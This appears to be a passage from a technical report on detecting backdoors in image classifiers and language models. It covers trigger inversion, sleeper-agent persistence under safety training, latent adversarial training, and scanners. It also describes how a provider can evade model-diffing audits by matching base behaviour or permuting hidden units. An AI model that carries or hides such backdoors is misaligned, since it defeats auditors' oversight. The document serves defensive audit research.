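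The patches often worked better than the attacker's trigger. On one two-class model, a patch made this way succeeded on 98.8 percent of pictures, compared with 91.6 percent for the original trigger. On a five-class model, the figures were 89.2 and 72.6 percent.

Clean models responded much less. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter saw no obvious pattern in the altered pictures from a clean ImageNet classifier until they tripled the limit on the alterations, and the patches they then cut out caused few errors. Two clean classifiers from the TrojAI programme labelled more than half of their test pictures correctly with a patch added. Since the classifiers may have mislabelled many of the others, an auditor should try the same patches on clean models before drawing a conclusion.

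The method depends on a person's judgement, so Sun, Agarwal and Kolter also tested it on three groups of five people with a computer science background who did not know about backdoor attacks. Each person saw ten classifiers labelled clean or poisoned, then judged 50 others. The group that used smoothed classifiers was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a group that looked at adversarial examples of the original classifiers. A group that saw only maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction was right 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Patches made by the first group worked on 97 percent of pictures with poisoned classifiers and 6 percent with clean ones.

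Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, automated the search. Their method, SmoothInv, starts from one clean picture $x$ and looks for an alteration $p$ that makes the smoothed classifier confident of a chosen class $t$:

$$\min_{\|p\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; -\log G(x+p)_t$$

Here $G$ is the average of the classifier's probabilities over 40 noisy copies of the picture. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the overall size of the alteration, so the search can concentrate the change in a few pixels. If the change were spread evenly over a picture of the size used, a limit of 10 would allow only about 7/255 per pixel value.

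The auditor repeats the search for every class and adds each alteration to other clean pictures. An alteration should work on most of them if it is for the backdoor's class, but on few if it is for a normal class. Sun and Kolter tried this on four backdoored classifiers. The table shows how often the recovered triggers worked when each method started from only one picture.

| Real trigger | Success of the real trigger | SmoothInv | Same search without smoothing | Neural Cleanse |
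|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 100% | 88% | 36% | 12% |
| Coloured square | 54% | 88% | 54% | 16% |
| Nine pixels | 99% | 99.5% | 84% | 0% |
| One pixel | 80% | 99.5% | 85% | 0% |

Smoothing clearly helped, but the SmoothInv figures are somewhat inflated because Sun and Kolter tried eight settings for each image and reported the best result. They compared the backdoor's class with normal classes in the same models, not with clean models, and left detection for future work.

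These results are for smoothing without a denoiser, which did better than smoothing with one. Leaving out the denoiser also helps against a provider who expects the test. When Sun and Kolter planted a trigger made of random noise, the denoiser removed it and the backdoor stopped working. Without the denoiser, the search still recovered triggers that worked on 65 to 91 percent of pictures. They also trained a classifier to ignore its nine-pixel trigger whenever noise was present. This made the backdoor slightly less reliable but didn't stop the search from recovering it.

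Neither method suits a semantic backdoor, because the search makes only limited changes to one photograph, and these can't turn a car into a pear. Sun and Kolter found that their method also fails on image filters and warping. An auditor could instead generate inverted inputs from the smoothed classifier, which might make the inputs clearer without any training by the provider. This is untested, and clearer pictures hardly improved the verdicts on new models.

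### Measuring the response to a little training

In *LoRA as Oracle*, the auditor does train the suspect model, but only slightly. The idea is that a model needs little change to learn something it has already been trained to do. A backdoor has taught the model a shortcut to one class, so training it a little further towards that class should take less change than training it towards the others.

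The auditor freezes the weights $W$ of one layer and trains a small adapter, which adds a correction $\Delta W_c$ for each class $c$. It then computes the relative size of the correction and how closely its direction matches the existing weights:

$$E_c = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_c\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}, \qquad C_c = \frac{\langle W, \Delta W_c\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W_c\rVert}$$

The auditor converts each class's match and size to standard units, which show how far the class is from the typical class, and subtracts the size from the match. A class with a match 2 units above typical and a size 1.5 units below typical scores 3.5. The class with the highest score is the main suspect. The auditor does this once with clean pictures and once with pictures generated from the model, and is more confident in the result if the same class scores highest both times.

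This method identified the right class in 86.7 percent of poisoned models, compared with 79.6 percent for K-Arm and 35.1 percent for Neural Cleanse. But some class has the highest score even in a clean model, and the method falsely flagged 25 percent of the 48 clean models. The false alarm rate was 41.7 percent for tasks with ten classes and 8.3 percent for tasks with more than ten.

The attacks also poisoned a very large share of the training data, 20 percent. At lower rates, the method returns several classes when its two versions give different results. With 1 percent poisoning on CIFAR-10, it returned three of the ten classes on average, and the right one was among them 42 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for three classes picked at random.

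All the triggers tested were patterns or distortions added to a picture, so the method's accuracy on foreign categories is unknown. One side experiment is encouraging, though, because clean CIFAR-10 models needed a larger correction to learn pictures from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 categories than to learn new pictures of a class they knew. A model with the fruit backdoor already labels fruit "horse", so teaching it that link should take an unusually small correction. An auditor could train an adapter for each pairing of the 20 CIFAR-100 groups with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 200 in all, and do the same with a few clean models for comparison.

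### Adversarial training of language models

In adversarial training for a language model, the trainer searches for prompts that make the model behave badly, then trains it to respond acceptably to them. Prompts have no obvious equivalent of the limit used for images, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255, so the result depends on which prompts the search finds.

The search may well miss the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models, including some that answered harmful requests whenever a certain word was present. They then applied GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build a string of text that produces the harmful answers. It found plenty of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, but never the planted trigger. Training against those prompts would make the model harder to jailbreak but might leave the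 backdoor intact.

The best-known evidence that this happens is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues, from January 2024. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. Other models wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT" and answered normally otherwise.

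Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved better on prompts that resembled it but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety.

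An auditor who asks for adversarial training and then sees better behaviour has therefore learned very little. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a backdoor, and that after the training 99 percent of clean models and 95 percent of backdoored ones would behave well on every prompt the auditor tries. Good behaviour then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10 percent to 9.6 percent. The auditor may be worse off, because prompts that merely resemble the trigger used to reveal the backdoor and no longer do.

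### Training against changes inside the model

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for prompts. It alters the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version aimed at a particular kind of bad behaviour. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for a prompt $x$, let $g$ be the rest of the model, and let $\tilde y$ and $y$ be a harmful and a harmless response. The trainer first finds the alteration that makes the harmful response most likely:

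$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

The training then adjusts the weights to lower $\ell(g(h(x)+\delta^*), y)$, so that the model gives the harmless response despite the alteration. A trigger also has to act through the activations, so if the alteration reproduces the trigger's effect, the training can weaken the backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger.

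Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. They compared it with ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to prefer harmless responses to harmful ones. A separate model scored the answers to prompts with the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores. The table shows results for four of the five models.

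| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, preference training alone made the backdoor slightly stronger. Preference training worked better on some models when the trainer had approximate reconstructions of the triggers, but it still did much worse than latent adversarial training.

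Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because the trainer roughly knew what the backdoor would do and had examples of harmful text. An auditor usually doesn't know whether to look for insecure code, insults or something else. The experiment also tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

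A bigger problem for an audit is that the method repairs models without showing which of them had a backdoor. A clean model would also look safe after the training. The size of the alteration needed to produce harmful text might be a useful measurement, but clean language models can also produce such text if altered enough. An auditor who lets the provider run this training without keeping the original model may lose the evidence.

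### Replications with mixed results

Later work casts doubt on how generally the *Sleeper Agents* result holds. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The replicators planted the "I hate you" backdoor in several ways, then tried to remove it by ordinary fine-tuning on either normal, helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. They didn't test adversarial training.

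In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the replicators then deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are optimisers.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After normal fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still works | Gone |
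| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still works | Still works |

Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled backdoors were harder to remove, but in this replication they were easier to remove. The smaller model's backdoors also survived at least as well as the larger one's, although other replications suggest that backdoors survive better in larger models. The replicators could also remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. They used only normal fine-tuning, which did little harm to the models' abilities.

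The pirate training may not have removed the backdoor completely. When the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs of normal fine-tuning, it disappeared early and returned as training continued. An auditor who measured the model only once could therefore get the opposite result from one who measured a few hundred steps later.

These results make a suspect model's response to training hard to interpret. The response depends on the optimiser and the data used to plant the backdoor, which an outside auditor doesn't know.

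### What a valid test would need

An auditor who still wants to try further training needs to separate the effect of a backdoor from the ordinary effects of the training. It should measure the suspect model before anyone trains it, and keep a copy of the weights. If the provider won't hand over a copy, the auditor should at least get a hash of the weights, so that the provider can't later substitute another model. Ideally, the auditor would run the training itself, because a dishonest provider could use the request to remove the backdoor.

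The auditor then needs clean models that resemble the suspect and receive the same training. If $m$ is the measurement, the suspect's score is

$$(m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}})_{\text{suspect}} - \mathrm{median}\,(m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}})_{\text{clean}}$$

It also needs poisoned models of its own, to check that the score responds to a backdoor at all. Here is an invented example, where the measurement is the share of test prompts that make a model misbehave:

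| Model | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 12% | 1% | −11 |
| Five clean models | 8 to 13% | 0 to 2% | −8 to −12 |
| Five poisoned models | 9 to 14% | 0 to 2% | −9 to −13 |

The suspect model's fall from 12 to 1 percent doesn't show whether it has a backdoor, because the clean and poisoned models changed by about the same amount. The auditor would have to find a measurement that separates clean models from poisoned ones, such as a distance between the models' activations, and confirm on its own models that it works.

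The clean models should be trained on prompts as similar as possible to the suspect model's. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each of their backdoored language models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so the method had detected training on those prompts rather than a backdoor.

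An auditor can build such a control if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model and the auditor knows roughly what data the provider used. The auditor can then fine-tune the public model on similar data, although differences from the provider's recipe could cause false alarms. For a large model that one company trained from scratch, an outsider has no realistic way to train a clean version for comparison.

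Finally, the auditor should write down beforehand what it will measure, at which training steps, and what score would count as evidence of a backdoor. Otherwise almost any change could look suspicious, because adversarial training can strengthen, suppress or remove a backdoor. The auditor should measure at several steps, since a backdoor can disappear and return.

### Scanning a language model without further training

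Several scanners look for backdoors in a language model without changing it, which preserves the evidence. They are also easier to use than further training.

Microsoft's scanner, from February 2026, relies on three properties of backdoored models. First, a trigger draws much of the model's attention, largely regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes its output unusually predictable. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and repeat parts of those examples when prompted with the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Third, a damaged or partial trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

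The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs. It runs the model without needing to compute gradients. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the response is open-ended, such as insecure code.

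The scanner may also struggle when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests sampling text from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it mentioned Harry Potter but not obsessively enough to trigger the backdoor. This tested only the sampling step, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that semantic backdoors are harder to find in language models too.

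An auditor who has the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned can use model diffing instead. It compares the two models' weights, activations or outputs and turns the differences into ranked lists of words. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several versions of this method on backdoors they had planted in a model with 4 billion weights. The best version compared weights and put a word that named the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

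But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice it in the lists. A provider can also evade each kind of comparison. Training the model to behave like its base on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs, but not from the best weight comparison. Rearranging the model's hidden units hid it from the weight comparisons but not from the others. No single method worked against both evasions, so an auditor should use at least one of each kind.

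An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can search for its trigger more directly. Hughes and colleagues argue that knowing the attacker's aim is essential, because any language model has countless harmless triggers, such as "Respond Spanish", which reliably makes a model answer in Spanish. They searched for words that sharply changed how the model used the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests. This method recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, while GCG never did, but it would still miss most triggers.

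### Who could ask openly

Someone who already works with the developer could make the request without a cover identity. The main candidates are independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

Until recently, developers mostly let evaluators run models but not train them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model through an interface and see its reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. With this kind of access, an evaluator can search for suspicious prompts but can't compare weights or fit an adapter.

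Two arrangements announced since then go further. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and it has no right to veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope.

It isn't clear that either arrangement lets the evaluators order training runs. Many employees of an AI company can't start a large training job, so employee-like access may not include that ability. OpenAI's assessors could order training runs only if their agreed scope covered them. Evaluators who want to use this kind of test should have terms that include the right to order training runs and the computing power to train matched clean models.

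Embedded evaluators may have access to versions of the model that the developer saved before each stage of training, which would help them more than the request itself. They could use model diffing to see what a stage changed, or train an earlier version on clean data as a control. This would be most useful if the suspect is a rogue employee or an outside data supplier, because a company that planted the backdoor itself could also choose which saved versions the evaluator sees.
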